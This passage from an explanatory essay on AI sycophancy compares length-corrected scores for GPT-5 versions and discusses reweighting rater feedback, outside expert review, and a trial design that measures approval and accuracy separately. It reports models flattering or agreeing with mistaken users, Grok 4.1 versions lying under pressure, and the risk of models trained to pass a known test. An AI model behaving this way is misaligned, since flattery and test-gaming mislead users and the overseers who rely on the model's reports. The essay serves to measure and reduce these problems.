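| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

After the correction for length, GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last. The correction may be too large, since some of the extra length may be useful to patients, but OpenAI publishes scores with and without it. A developer could estimate a similar correction for agreement by having one model answer the same questions more and less agreeably and measuring how much users' ratings change.

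Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend correcting the training data as well. They advise developers to recruit more representative raters and to check whether raters prefer agreeable answers too often when the user is wrong or unreceptive to disagreement. Developers would then reweight the raters' comparisons so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. The researchers haven't tested this.

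One correction wouldn't fit every dataset. Among Chatbot Arena's users, the advantage of agreeable answers rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among the paid workers in HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Medicare can use the same coefficients for every hospital because all hospitals give the same survey.

Even a huge dataset can also contain too few comparisons of a particular kind. If only 100 comparisons involve a user who is wrong about a moral question, the standard error of the agreeable answers' advantage is about 7 to 10 points, depending on the number of ties. An advantage of 3 points could easily be chance, and correcting for it might make the data worse. Developers can also filter feedback before training, for example by discarding thumbs-up clicks on answers that a fact-checker finds wrong, but this works only where there are facts to check.

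### Experts and outsiders

The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o support the case for peer review, and OpenAI has since brought in outside experts on some subjects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80 percent fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards for responding to people in distress. These experts didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI set the standards and reported the results itself.

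More recently, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations designed to draw out unhealthy emotional reliance on the assistant. About 3.7 percent of the model's messages broke the rules, compared with 0.5 percent for its predecessor, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI released the model after a trial with real users showed no increase in such messages. Unlike the GPT-4o trial, this one measured the problem itself as well as user approval.

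When one copy of Claude grades another, neither depends on the user, but they may share blind spots, much as professors in the same department may share a view of good teaching. Outsiders are less likely to share them. OpenAI used outside testers to look for ways to trick GPT-6 Astra into breaking its rules. Most of the independent evidence on sycophancy comes from researchers who test models after release, when they can embarrass a company but can't stop the launch. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models is one example.

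### A common limit

Each of these measures is one company's choice, and a competitor can choose differently. xAI released Grok 4.1 about three months after OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that its two versions took the top places on a test of emotional intelligence. They also lied under pressure 49 and 46 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the previous model. A company can also loosen its own rules. In April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

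A limit like Harvard's would require a common test. OpenAI's score of 0.052 and xAI's of 0.19 come from different tests, so they aren't comparable. xAI's use of Anthropic's test suggests that sharing one is practical. But if the limit applied to an average, a developer could meet it with an assistant that still flattered users about their relationships, as long as it was frank about facts. Developers could also train their models to pass a test they had seen.

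A limit may be less urgent than at Harvard. Conlon and Schwardmann found little demand for extra flattery, so a developer that acts alone may lose few users, at least among those seeking impersonal advice.

### Approval on one sample, accuracy on another

Medical research also suggests a way to check whether the versions of an assistant that users like best are the ones that give the best answers. For *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi and colleagues measured doctors' low-value care in one sample of patients and their ratings in another. A developer could measure approval on one sample of conversations and accuracy on another, in four steps:

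1. Assign users at random to different versions of the assistant.
2. Calculate each version's approval rate from one random sample of its rated conversations.
3. Draw a second random sample from all its conversations, whether or not users rated them. Graders who can't see the ratings check the facts and whether the assistant corrected mistaken users.
4. Compare approval and accuracy across versions.

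Measuring approval and accuracy on the same conversations could mislead. Assistants tend to get easy questions right, and users tend to like the answers, so both measures would rise together within any version. A version that happened to get more easy questions would also look better on both. With separate samples, getting more easy questions by chance affects only one measure. Random assignment also solves a problem that Sanghavi and colleagues couldn't, because patients choose their doctors.

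Suppose one user in five is mistaken about something. Version A corrects 90 percent of these users and version B corrects 50 percent. Both versions answer the other four in five accurately 95 percent of the time. Of the users who are corrected, 60 percent approve of the answer, compared with 90 percent of everyone else.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 84.6% | 87.0% |
| Accurate answers | 94% | 86% |

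A trial that measured only approval would favor version B. With 10,000 ratings per version, the standard error of the 2.4-point difference is about half a point, so the company would be confident in the wrong choice. The accuracy check would need far fewer conversations, because even with 1,000 per version the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 1.3 points. This suits developers, since ratings are easier to collect than careful accuracy checks. Sanghavi and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with far more patients' bills than ratings.

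Comparing many versions of an assistant would show whether the ones users prefer also tend to be more accurate. If they do, link 1 of the critics' chain matters little for that assistant. If they tend to be less accurate, choosing releases by approval will tend to make the assistant less accurate. With ten versions, the correlation between approval and accuracy has to be at least about 0.63 to be statistically significant, but with 40 versions about 0.31 is enough. A large developer may have 40 versions to compare, since OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them.

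The developer should also report results for mistaken users separately, because Version B corrects 40 percentage points fewer of them, yet this lowers overall accuracy by only 8 points. People would have to check the graders too, since OpenAI's fact-checking model for GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on only 75 percent of claims. OpenAI believes the model was right in most of the disagreements it inspected.

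Some of the accuracy check could happen before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and graded the result for rule-breaking. This exposes no users to the new model, but the conversations might have gone differently if users had been talking to it from the start. OpenAI warns that the method's estimates are sometimes significantly biased.
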